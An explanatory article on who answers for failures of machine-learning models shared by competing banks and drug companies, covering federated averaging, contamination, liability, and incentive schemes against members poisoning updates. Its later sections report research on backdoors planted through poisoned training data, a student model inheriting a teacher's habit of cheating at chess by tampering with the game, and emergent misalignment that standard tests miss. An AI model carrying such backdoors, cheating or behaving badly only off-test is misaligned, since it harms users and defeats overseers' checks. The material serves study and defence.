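# Models shared by rival institutions: who is responsible when they fail

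## What does it mean for rivals to share a model, and what can go wrong with it?

A shared model is a trained machine-learning model that several competing institutions rely on, either directly or as the base for other models. Banks share models that score card payments for fraud. Drug companies share models that predict how a molecule binds to a protein, and software firms build rival products on the same downloadable language model. Rivals usually share a model because one trained on data from many institutions tends to do better than one trained on data from a single institution. A bank records only its own part of a payment's route, and a drug company has data only on the compounds its own chemists tested.

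Sharing a model also spreads mistakes. If one institution's records contain an error, training can build it into the model, and every other institution then applies it to customers who have never dealt with the first institution. Who should answer for the harm depends a good deal on how the sharing works, especially on two roles. A member is an institution that contributes data, updates or expertise to a shared model and uses the result. The coordinator runs the training for the members and may be one of them, an outside vendor or a company they own together.

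### Four ways of sharing

The most direct way for rivals to share a model is to pool their records. Members send them to a coordinator, which trains one scoring model for everybody. FICO, an American analytics company, runs its Falcon fraud-detection service this way, using data from more than 10,000 financial institutions. (VantageScore, which the three large American credit bureaus jointly own, does something similar for credit scores.) FICO's data scientists see the records but not the account details. According to FICO's *A Global Hub of Payments Data for Fighting Fraud*, a hashing algorithm anonymises the records by scrambling identifying details, and each record is labelled as fraud or not fraud. FICO also controls the model's weights, the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how the model responds to an input. Falcon then deploys the model for each bank, as Machine Learning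 Times describes, so each bank judges its own customers with a model that it did not build and that was trained mostly on other banks' records.

In federated learning, each member keeps its records and sends only model updates to the coordinator. According to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, five drug companies, including AbbVie and Takeda, used federated learning to fine-tune OpenFold3, an open model of protein structure, on more than 20,000 private structures. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller dataset for a particular use. The companies did not see one another's structures, and Apheris, the vendor that coordinated the work, saw none of them. Under the contract, the weights belong to the participating members, and each can run the model for itself. Amsen (2026), in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*, had described the same collaboration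 as improving the public tool for everyone, so who holds the finished model depends on the contract, not on the technique.

The coordinator can also be a competitor or an industry cooperative rather than a neutral vendor. Eli Lilly lets other drug companies use its prediction tools through a platform called TuneLab and in return trains the tools on their data. Swift (2025), a payment-messaging cooperative owned by its members, ran a fraud-detection trial with 13 financial institutions and managed the central server itself, according to Finextra's *Google Cloud joins with Swift in fight against fraud*. The jointly trained model was twice as effective at finding known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data, although the ten million transactions in the trial were artificial.

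Companies can also jointly build an open-weight model, whose trained weights others may download and modify. In the Nemotron Coalition, which NVIDIA (2026) announced in March, NVIDIA and the French developer Mistral build the base model, and other AI companies add data, tests and expertise. Whoever runs a training stage needs access to the data for that stage. The builders control the weights until they release them. After that, each downloader controls a copy and decides how to deploy it, and the builders have no practical way to recall the copies.

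In the loosest form of sharing, which needs no agreement, rivals take the same base model and each fine-tunes it alone. The OpenFold3 project compared its joint model with models of this kind, each trained on a single company's structures, and the joint model beat them all. In this arrangement, each company alone sees its data, controls its version and deploys it. The companies share only the base model, including any flaws it had, and they may not know who else has built on it. A base model can have many users. Boltz-2, another open model that predicts how molecules bind, has passed 1.2 million downloads, and its developer Regina Barzilay told Amsen that most users design drugs.

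### One round of federated averaging

In federated learning, the coordinator combines the members' influence on the model without ever handling their records. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard method, federated averaging, which was devised at Google for training on mobile phones. With a handful of institutions in place of phones, one round goes as follows.

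1. The coordinator sends the current model, w(t), to every member.
2. Each member k trains that model on its own records. It takes a small batch, computes how the error on that batch would change with each weight, shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error, and moves to the next batch, often for several passes through the whole set. It ends up with a local model, w_k(t+1).
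3. Each member sends its local model back.
4. The coordinator averages the local models, giving more say to members with more records:

$$w(t+1) = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k(t+1)$$

Here n_k is the number of member k's records and n is the total for all members. The average becomes the new shared model, and the next round starts from it.

If five banks, A to E, train a fraud model this way with a million records each, every bank's share, n_k/n, is one fifth. In a simplified case, a single weight sets how strongly a small firm's transfer abroad counts as a sign of fraud. Banks A to D return 0.1 for this weight and Bank E returns 0.9, so the new shared value is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9)/5 = 0.26. All five banks receive it, although the first four found nothing in their own records to justify more than 0.1. A real neural network spreads such a pattern over many weights, but the coordinator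 averages each of them in the same way.

So federated learning hides a member's records without hiding their influence. There is a special case in which this is exact. If each member takes just one training step per round, using all its records at once, then averaging the results gives the same model as one step on the pooled records:

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\bigl[w(t) - \eta \nabla F_k(w(t))\bigr] = w(t) - \eta \nabla f(w(t))$$

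F_k is the average error on member k's records, f is the average error on all members' records, ∇ gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η is the size of the step. In that case, a wrong label in Bank E's files has exactly the same effect as it would in a shared database.

In practice members take many steps between averages, because sending a large model is slow. The five drug companies took ten, according to Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation*. The equality then holds only roughly, and averaging can go badly wrong. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of models to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. Averaging two models that had started from different random weights produced a bad model, but if they had started from the same weights, the average did much better on the full training set than either model alone. This is why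 every round begins by giving all members the same model.

One participant has more influence over a shared model when the participants are institutions rather than phones, because there are far fewer of them. *Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins, 2025) puts the usual number at 2 to 100 when the participants are organisations. One phone among a million hardly matters, but one bank among five supplies a fifth of the updates. McMahan and colleagues left corrupted updates out of their study. They saw no reason to store updates after use, and they considered it a privacy advantage that their method can average updates without knowing where they came from. This protects phone owners well, but five banks that did the same would not have the evidence to work out, a year later, whose update had introduced a fault.

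### What counts as contamination

Contamination is anything in the training material or the inherited weights that makes a model behave worse or makes it look better than it is. The four kinds are honest errors, poisoning, hidden traits and leaked test questions.

Some failures are honest mistakes. *Revealing the influence of participant failures on model quality* (Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins, 2026) lists software bugs and wrong configuration among the reasons a member may send false results. In one example, a member computes a different measure of quality from the one the coordinator wanted. Labels can also be wrong, and two companies may record the same thing differently. Before the OpenFold3 run, the partners had to agree on a common format and quality thresholds. Each company then checked its own data, because nobody could inspect the data centrally.

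Poisoning is deliberate. A member may add noise to its updates, mislabel records, or plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The coordinator receives a long list of numbers either way, and often cannot tell from the numbers alone whether the sender was malicious or careless.

A model trained on another model's text, or built from its weights, can inherit that model's hidden tendencies along with its skills. This can happen even if nobody at the developer put them there, and reading the training text may not reveal them. For example, a firm that fine-tunes a base model containing a backdoor may pass the backdoor on to its customers.

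Leaked test questions, by contrast, make a model's test scores unreliable without necessarily making its conduct worse. A model trained on the test questions scores well because it has already seen them, and the members who share it then trust it more than they should. Rivals find this hard to rule out. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that in MELLODDY, a project in which ten drug companies trained a model together from 2019 to 2022, even the information that one company's compounds resembled another's was sensitive. The partners therefore could not compare their files directly to check whether one company's test compounds were in another's training data. A fixed rule solves part of the problem. If every company assigns compounds to training or testing by the same calculation on their structure, the same compound is assigned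 the same way everywhere, and no company has to reveal its list. The OpenFold3 partners likewise agreed on a standard for splitting their data blind.

Missing data can also make a model look better than it is. In 2025 image-classification experiments by Stricker and colleagues, a member with distinctive data dropped out and took its test images with it, so the remaining members' scores overstated how good the model was.

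### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose the trouble at the five banks is an honest error. Bank E's records wrongly label small firms' transfers abroad as fraud, the shared model learns the pattern, and all five banks freeze the accounts of small firms that send money abroad. An importer that banks with Bank B can no longer pay its supplier. Whether Bank E is responsible involves four separate questions, which can have different answers.

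Whether a bank's data caused a failure is a factual question about the model's training. Bank E's labels caused the freeze if the model, trained without them, would have let the transfer through. This doesn't mean Bank E is to blame, and Bank B's decision to freeze accounts based on a score was also a cause.

A party is to blame if it took less care than others could reasonably expect. Bank E may have caused the freeze without being to blame, if its labels had passed every sensible check. The coordinator might deserve blame for never testing the model on small firms, and so might Bank B if it ignored a month of complaints.

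Who owes compensation depends on law and contract. The importer banks with Bank B and may never have heard of Bank E. Bank B may have to pay even though its own records were clean, and then try to recover the money from Bank E. Members can also agree beforehand who pays, regardless of fault. They do not always settle such things before they start. *S’pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing* (Chiang, 2026) reported that five banks in Singapore were already pooling transaction data in November 2026, while a study to design the scheme's governance was to begin only in early 2027.

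Each institution owes its regulatory duty to its own supervisor, and that duty can exist even when nobody has lost money. If the rules require a bank to test a model before using it, a bank that skips the test is in breach even if the model turns out to be excellent. Paying the importer does not satisfy the duty either.

People often switch between these meanings. An engineer at Bank E who writes "our labels caused this" is describing a dataset, but the importer's lawyer will read that as an admission of fault.

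### What rivalry changes

If the five banks were branches of one bank, Bank E's labels would be a quality control problem. Head office would want the error found, could open any file to find it, and would bear the loss wherever it fell. Competitors have no head office, and one may gain from another's trouble, for example when an importer leaves Bank B and needs a new bank. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) presents a formal model of joint training in which a firm's reward rises when its own model is good and also when the other firms' models are poor. In this setting, a firm can send manipulated updates while keeping a cleaner version for itself. Bank E, though honest, has a milder form of the same option. Once it discovers the bad labels, it can quietly correct its own copy and leave its four competitors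 to go on freezing good customers.

A shared threat can outweigh this. Machine Learning Times recounts how banks first pooled their data because growing card fraud threatened the whole industry. But the gain from sharing is sometimes small, and it may go to members who contributed less data. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* describes the improvements in MELLODDY as modest, despite its 2.6 billion confidential measurements. Andrew Buchanan, formerly of AstraZeneca, told Amsen, "If you put a lot of data in, you didn't get much out." A member in that position has little commercial reason to pay to clean its records for the others' benefit.

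Secrecy makes the problem harder to find. Competitors often join only on condition that nobody sees their data, so the other four banks cannot open Bank E's files and notice the faulty labels. Bank E could speak up, but it would have to admit its bad records to the injured firms, its supervisor and four competitors at once. If it says nothing, the frozen accounts look like a fault of the model, which belongs to all five banks.

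## Why would a member damage a model that it also uses?

A member can damage a shared model for the others and still keep a good copy for itself, because it knows how it altered its own update and can reverse the change. Dorner and colleagues modeled joint training among rivals as a game and found that, without safeguards, a member benefits from adding noise to its updates, and benefits more as it adds more noise.

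### The game, with five members

In the simplest version there is one round of training and one thing to learn, say the average size of a fraudulent transfer. Each of the N members works out the average in its own records and sends it to the coordinator, who averages the N figures and returns the result. If e_i is the expected squared error of member i's final estimate, the member's reward is

$$R_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} e_j \;-\; \lambda_i\, e_i$$

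The first term is the average error of the other members, so their mistakes count in member i's favour. The second is the member's own error, weighted by λ_i. This weight is large for a bank that mostly wants to catch fraud and small for one that mostly wants its rivals to miss it.

A member may add random noise to the figure it sends, which up to a point has the same effect as hiding a random part of its records. When the average comes back, the member subtracts its own noise divided by the number of members. The other members cannot do this because they don't know the noise.

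Suppose each of five members would have an error of 1 if it used only its own records. If all five send honest figures, the average has a fifth of that error, or 0.2. Now one member adds noise with a variance of 10. Averaging divides the noise by 5 and its variance by 25, so the others' error rises by 10/25 = 0.4, to 0.6. The cheat removes the noise from its own copy and stays at 0.2. Its reward rises by 0.4 whatever its λ, because cheating doesn't make its own model less accurate. Even a member that cares a hundred times more about its own accuracy than about its rivals' failures gains by cheating.

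The victims can partly defend themselves by giving their own records more weight. If they knew how much noise to expect, their best blend would be two parts of the returned average to one part of their own figure, which would cut their error to 0.47. But the cheat can then raise the variance to 100. The victims' best reply is five parts of their own figure to one part of the average, which leaves their error at 0.87. As long as the noise is finite, the average still holds some information, so the victims do best to give it a little weight, and more noise therefore hurts them. This is why Dorner and colleagues find no Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no member gains by departing alone) with finite manipulation. As the noise grows without limit, the average becomes worthless and the victims' error returns to 1.

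In practice, a member that sent absurd figures would give itself away. If the noise is capped, the game does have an equilibrium, in which every member adds the maximum noise. With a cap at variance 10, all five members have an error of 0.73. That is far worse than the 0.2 they could have had, but still better than working alone, so they still have reason to stay in the pool.

### Making noise expensive

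Dorner and colleagues propose that each member pay C times the squared distance between its update and the average update. The coordinator divides each payment equally among the other members. It can do this using only the updates, without knowing the right answer or who is cheating.

The right size for C follows from a short calculation. Noise with variance v moves the average by 1/N of the noise. The cheat's update therefore moves away from the average by (N−1)/N of the noise, and everyone else's by 1/N of it. This raises the cheat's charge by Cv(N−1)²/N² and each other member's by Cv/N². Since the coordinator shares out the others' payments too, the cheat gets Cv/N² back. Cheating earns it v/N², as before, so honesty pays better if

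$$C\,\frac{(N-1)^2-1}{N^2}\,v \;>\; \frac{v}{N^2}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad C > \frac{1}{(N-1)^2-1}$$

With five members, the threshold for C is 1/15. Noise of variance 10 adds 6.4 to the cheat's squared distance and 0.4 to each other member's. At C = 1/15, the cheat pays an extra 6.4/15 and gets 0.4/15 back, a net payment of 0.4. It gains the same amount from its rivals' errors, so it breaks even. At C = 0.1, its net payment would be 0.6, leaving it 0.2 worse off.

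Honest members also differ from the average by chance, so they pay too, but if everyone is honest, each member expects to receive as much as it pays. If the payments weren't shared out, the threshold would be slightly lower, at 1/16, but each honest member would lose 0.05 on average. If the others are honest, joining is better than working alone for any member with a λ above N/(N−1)², or about 0.31 here.

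The scheme cannot work with two members, because they are always equally far from their midpoint and their payments cancel at any C. The scheme also treats money and accuracy as interchangeable. The cheat's 0.4 is an amount of squared error, so five banks would have to agree on its dollar value before they could charge anyone.

### Paying in accuracy

If members cannot settle payments in money, the coordinator can reduce the accuracy of the models they receive instead. It adds noise to the result it returns to each member, with a variance of C times the squared distance between that member's update and the average, so a member whose update is suspiciously far from the average gets a worse model.

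This hurts honest members more, because the coordinator can pass money on to the others but not lost accuracy. In the five-member example with λ = 1, the threshold for C is again 1/15, and at that level each honest member has an error of 0.25 instead of 0.2.

The original theorem was also missing an assumption, which the team discovered when they used a language model to try to formalise their results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Without it, a member could ignore the returned model and rely entirely on its own records. The coordinator's noise would then not affect that member, so the member could send unlimited noise and ruin the others' models while its own error stayed at 1. The corrected theorem therefore limits how much weight a member gives to its own records.

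The coordinator can loosen this limit by raising C, but that can also increase the error for honest members. In the example, C = 1 covers members who give their own records up to 82% of the weight, but it leaves honest members with an error of 0.6, as much as the original attack did. The threat of a worse model can deter a rival that wants to use the model, but it does little to deter one that joined only to do harm.

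### Handwriting and tweets

Dorner and colleagues prove that when training takes many rounds, a large enough charge in each round keeps the noise as small as the coordinator likes. The proof assumes an error function shaped like a simple bowl, which neural networks don't have, so the researchers also ran experiments.

The experimenters trained one network on FeMNIST, a collection of about 818,000 handwritten characters by 3,597 writers, and another to judge the sentiment of Twitter posts. Each writer represented one member. In each of 10,650 steps, three random members computed updates from 90% of their data, and the other 10% served as test data. A third of the members cheated by adding noise to their updates. The experimenters counted the final model's loss, a measure of its error on the test data, as the cheats' reward.

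Without a charge, members profited from adding noise. Noise at level 9 raised the loss on FeMNIST by 0.042, and the Twitter model was more fragile, with level 5 raising its loss by 0.079. A large enough charge made adding almost no noise the best choice on both datasets. On FeMNIST, C = 0.00005 was enough to make level 9 unprofitable. At four times that charge, and with everyone honest, 90% of the members paid less than 0.006 on average, a seventh of the increase in loss that level 9 noise would have caused. Twitter needed larger charges, and at the highest one a tenth of the honest members paid more than 0.034.

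A common defence against outliers is to take the median of the members' updates instead of the mean. On FeMNIST, members still had an incentive to cheat under the median, because they could do as much damage by adding more noise. The charge deterred cheating with the median too.

This is good evidence that the charge makes noise unprofitable in real networks. But thousands of writers who meet in random groups of three are not much like five banks that meet in every round and can plan ahead. Also, nobody in the experiment chose to cheat. The experimenters set the noise levels and calculated which would have been most profitable.

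The same reservation applies to *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (Commey, Sarpong and colleagues, 2025), which describes a different scheme to make poisoning unprofitable. When half the members deliberately mislabelled handwritten digits, the model reached 96.7% accuracy, only 0.3 points less than when 30% did. The attackers in this test carried on regardless, so it shows that the model withstood them but not whether the scheme would have made a real attacker stop.

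### Who pays by mistake, and who gets away

An honest member's figure can also be far from the average. Suppose Bank E has many customers who trade abroad, and its honest figure is about 3.2 away from the figure the other four banks share. At C = 1/15 it pays about 0.4, as much as the cheat paid for adding noise. The coordinator cannot tell from the updates that Bank E just has unusual customers.

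Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that members who expect to be outliers may stay away, although a model often needs their data to work for everyone. They advise keeping C low and using the scheme only where the members' data plausibly come from a common source. The second condition is hard for banks to meet, because they often compete by serving different kinds of customers.

A narrow backdoor, by contrast, affects so few inputs that the update planting it can stay close to the average. In the example, an update 0.1 away from the others costs its sender 0.0004, which would hardly deter a member with something to gain from a backdoor.

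Members can also collude. Dorner and colleagues expect the charge to work against small groups but not large ones. If three of the five members send the same false figure, the average moves more than halfway towards it. The two honest members are then further from the average than the other three, so they pay them.

The charge also requires the coordinator to see every member's update. Many pools prevent this with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates. According to *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026), all earlier schemes for keeping members truthful depend on a central server. Dorner and colleagues suggest that their own scheme could work without one if members sent their updates publicly and could credibly commit to the payments, but rivals who chose federated learning for its secrecy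 are unlikely to agree to make their updates public.

### Damage without a grudge

A member may distort a shared model without wishing to hurt anyone. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) shows that differences in members' data are enough to cause this. In its example, four members train a model with a single weight, whose best values for them are 0, 1, 2 and 0.5. The third member's error rises three times as steeply as the others' as the weight moves away from its best value. Honest training settles on 1.25. If the first member triples its updates, training settles on 0.94, which cuts that member's error from 1.56 to 0.88 and raises the third member's from 3.69 to 5.39.

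So honest members that the deviation charge penalises for having unusual data also have a reason to exaggerate. Chakarov and colleagues designed a payment rule for this situation, under which the coordinator breaks even. The rule removed the incentive to exaggerate in tests on FeMNIST, Twitter posts and text from Shakespeare, though the amount members may have to pay depends on how much their data differ.

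Members can also damage the model while trying to raise its test score. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 30 members trained a classifier on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in ten classes. The public score covered only five of the classes. In one run, 30% of the members threw away their images of the other five and tuned their training to the public test. The public score rose from 0.868 to 0.972, and overall accuracy rose slightly, from 0.877 to 0.888. An operator who watched only those two measures would have thought the model had improved, but accuracy on the five hidden classes fell from 0.898 to 0.862.

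The obvious remedy is to make the score measure what matters. Kim and colleagues gave the neglected classes 60% of the weight in the public score, which reduced the accuracy lost to gaming from 0.052 to 0.029. Penalties helped less. In a separate simulation, increasing them fivefold reduced the share of welfare lost to gaming only from 67% to 64%.

They also tested how well a coordinator could measure the damage by auditing only some of the members. When it audited a quarter of them, it ranked six kinds of gaming by harm almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.94. When it audited half, the correlation was only 0.77. It is odd that more auditing gave a worse ranking, and this suggests that six cases are too few to show how much auditing is enough.

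Privacy protection seems to increase the damage from gaming somewhat. When members added noise to their updates for privacy, the estimated loss from gaming doubled from 5.5% to 11%, but most of that increase came from the noise itself, which made the honest model worse too. Compared with an honest model trained under the same noise, the accuracy lost to gaming grew only from 0.054 to 0.063.

A member may also free-ride, joining for the model without spending anything on useful data. It may send random numbers or an update of all zeros. Random numbers cost it money under the deviation charge, but zeros might not. Late in training, honest updates are mostly chance variation around zero, so a member that sends zeros can be closer to the average than the honest members are. It would then receive money from the sharing-out for doing nothing. Dorner and colleagues' theorem for many rounds does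 not cover sending zeros, because it applies only to members who add noise to an honest update.

*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) describes a reward that better discourages manipulated updates. The coordinator reduces each number in an update to its sign and checks whether a member's signs correlate with those of its peers. An update of zeros gives the same value everywhere, so it can't correlate with the peers' signs. In tests on fine-tuning a language model, members who reversed their signs earned about −0.37 to −0.46, and out-of-date updates earned less the older they were. None of the manipulations tested earned more than honest updates.

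### When sharing with a rival pays

How tempting it is to weaken a partner depends on the market. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, analyse two firms whose costs fall as their models get more data. A rival's records lower a firm's own costs, but the rival's costs fall as well, and it can then take customers. If the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, firm i gains from full sharing when

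$$(2-\gamma)\left[n_i^{-r} - (n_i+n_j)^{-r}\right] \;>\; \gamma\left[n_j^{-r} - n_i^{-r}\right]$$

Here n_i and n_j are the numbers of records the firm and its rival hold, γ approaches 1 as their products become interchangeable, and r is larger when the task is easier to learn. The left side reflects what the firm saves by using the pooled data, and the right side reflects the lead it gives up. If the products don't compete (γ is zero or negative), the firm always gains by sharing.

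With γ = 0.8 and r = 1, a firm gains from pooling data only if its rival brings at least 39% of the combined records. This threshold falls to 28% if the firms' products are less similar (γ = 0.3) and to 37% if the task is harder (r = 0.5). It rises to 43% if the firms compete on price, which is fiercer. A large bank may therefore have good reason to refuse a small one, even though the small one would gain a great deal. If the firms can share part of their data, the smaller firm shares all of its data and the larger one shares only a fraction, which shrinks to almost nothing when the larger firm has far more data.

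Tsoy and Konstantinov assume that all the data are of the same kind and that nobody cheats. But the temptation to cheat would probably follow a similar pattern, since a firm gains most from a rival's mistakes when both sell the same thing.

A firm can quietly weaken its partners by declaring fewer records than it has, because it can still train its own model on all of them while its partners get less. Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, propose a contract to prevent this. The firm with the most records receives everybody else's, and each of the others receives just enough for its accuracy to rise by the same proportion. The firms' market shares then stay in the same ratio, so no firm loses share to a partner it has helped. If each extra record improves accuracy less than the one before, no firm gains by under-declaring.

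In a test on Expedia hotel bookings, with 20,000 records split among two to ten imaginary firms, the contract raised profits by 8% to 68%. The gains were largest for hard prediction tasks and firms of similar size. The condition about extra records did not quite hold in these data. Even so, a single firm could gain at most 0.038% of its profit by under-declaring, or 1.42% when two firms did it at once.

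However, the contract covers only the number of records, and the theory behind it assumes that all records are equally good. A firm that supplies the required number of records therefore fulfils the contract even if the labels are wrong.

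## How does one member's contamination reach the others?

One member's contamination reaches the others through the average, and averaging weakens some faults much more than others. Random noise shrinks in each average, and because its direction changes each round, much of what remains cancels over time. A consistent error pushes the model in the same direction every round, so it can build up until something in the other members' data counteracts it.

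### When four banks don't outweigh one

In the five-bank example, whenever Bank E trains the model, its mislabelled records pull the weight on small firms' transfers abroad to 0.9. The first average raises the shared weight from 0.1 to 0.26.

What happens next depends on the other four banks' customers. If Banks A to D have plenty of such transfers, correctly labelled, their training pulls the weight back to 0.1 every round and the average stays at 0.26. If they have none, nothing in their records bears on this weight, so they return it as they received it. The second round then gives (4 × 0.26 + 0.9)/5 = 0.39, and after t rounds the weight is

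$$w(t) = 0.9 - 0.8\left(\tfrac{4}{5}\right)^{t}$$

After ten rounds it is 0.81. In this case averaging has only delayed the error.

Real banks fall somewhere between these extremes, and a bank's influence on the model depends on its share of the relevant records. Suppose each bank has a million records. Bank E has 2,000 transfers abroad by small firms, all wrongly labelled as fraud, and each of the others has 50, all correctly labelled as legitimate. Bank E supplies only a fifth of all the records, but 91% of the records of such transfers carry its wrong label. A model trained on them would treat such a transfer as probable fraud, and Bank B would freeze its importer's account. If each of the other banks also had 2,000 such transfers, correctly labelled, only 20% of the labels on these transfers would be wrong.

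### A few documents among billions of words

The same reasoning suggests that more clean data won't help if none of it bears on the fault. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models more text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to plant a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a certain phrase.

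The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. Similarly, raising the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

This is probably because ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger phrase, so training on it doesn't undo the backdoor. A small contributor to a jointly built language model could then do as much damage as a large one. But producing gibberish is a crude fault, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also trained each model in one place, without averaging updates from separate members.

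### Backdoors in joint training

Researchers were already arguing about backdoors in federated learning in 2019 and 2020. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) says that a weakness of these attacks was that they did not last long, and that later ones were designed to last longer. *BackFed* (2025) points out that results were also hard to compare because research groups used different set-ups. The evidence for language models is still thin. In October 2026, *FedGraph* still described backdoors in their federated fine-tuning as underexplored.

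*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) reports a simulation in which ten members jointly fine-tuned language models to answer factual questions. No member was malicious, but some had unknowingly trained on outside data that someone else had poisoned. When poisoned examples made up a tenth of the data and all ten members had some, the backdoor worked on 93% to 99.5% of the questions that contained the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly fell.

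The backdoor worked less than 1% of the time when only one member had poisoned data, but more than 60% of the time when four did. Dilution therefore protected the group from a single contaminated member, which seems to conflict with the 250-document result. One possible reason is that averaging cuts a lone member's effect on the shared model to a tenth in each round, and training stopped after 100 rounds, before those effects had added up. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that the backdoor's effect on the updates peaked later when fewer members had poisoned data.

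The result also means the source of the data can matter more than the number of careless members. If four banks buy records from the same vendor, the vendor's errors push all four updates in the same direction. Each bank could truthfully say that its own contribution alone would have done no harm.

Honest training can also gradually remove a backdoor. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that outside trainers update one at a time. It proves that a backdoor's chance of success falls to zero if the owner picks trainers at random, checks some of their work and penalises cheats. In the paper's experiments, checking 10% of the training steps was enough to suppress the backdoors.

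The proof assumes that attackers don't know when training will end, because a backdoor planted in the last few steps has no time to fade. Banks that agree on a training timetable would know when it ends. Fading also wouldn't help much with Bank E's labels, because Bank E would repeat the same honest mistake every round.

A fault in the shared model may come from the coordinator rather than a member. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) studies backdoors planted by a malicious coordinator, the only party that handles every update.

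### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed one language model, the teacher, to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model, the student, trained on those numbers and began naming owls as its favourite animal. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that this worked only when both models came from the same base model.

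Cloud and colleagues explain this geometrically. Acquiring the preference moves the teacher's weights in some direction away from the base model. A student that starts from the same base and learns to imitate the teacher, even on unrelated material, tends to move in a similar direction and so picks up the preference.

Rivals that build on the same open-weight base automatically share a starting point. If one of them contributes text written by its own model, the others could pick up that model's quirks, no matter how carefully they read the text first.

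More serious traits than a fondness for owls can pass this way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student was trained only on numbers, yet it answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and none with male names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at computer chess by tampering with the game. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the cheating trait. Transfer was always incomplete, and in several experiments it was stronger when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of the finished text.

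Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it depends on LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions placed before a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13% when the experimenters left them out.

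Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model. A shared base was not strictly necessary, but it helped a great deal. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students favoured the target animal more than any student in the control group did, and the median rise among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order, 19% of students did, and the median rise among them was 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between two unrelated model families, OLMo and Qwen. The risk is therefore mainly among rivals that share a base.

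### Narrow faults that spread to other subjects

A fault can also spread within a model, from the subject of the bad data to other subjects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick cash (recounted in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

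Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it did not appear when the training code was secure, or when insecure code was requested for teaching purposes. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate of misalignment was 20% on eight questions picked to show interesting behaviour but 6% on the 48 chosen in advance.

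Diluting the bad data seems to help at first. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI mixed good and bad examples in different proportions in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. A member that supplied a fifth of the data would be below both levels, even if all of it were bad.

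But the misalignment may only be hidden. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of one-fifth insecure code and four-fifths helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the usual test questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3% when the prompt also asked for the answer in the form of Python code. Members that ran only the usual tests would have approved this model, and misaligned answers would then have appeared at any member whose customers wrote prompts resembling the insecure code.

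Some models are more vulnerable than others. Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models and found the effect consistently in only two, both very large. In five of the seven training runs where it appeared, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the training taught. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and scored the change in behaviour from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible). The models' averages ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, with no clear link to size. The model with the highest average also became less competent, which may explain part of its score. They trained each model only once on each dataset, so the exact ranking could change.

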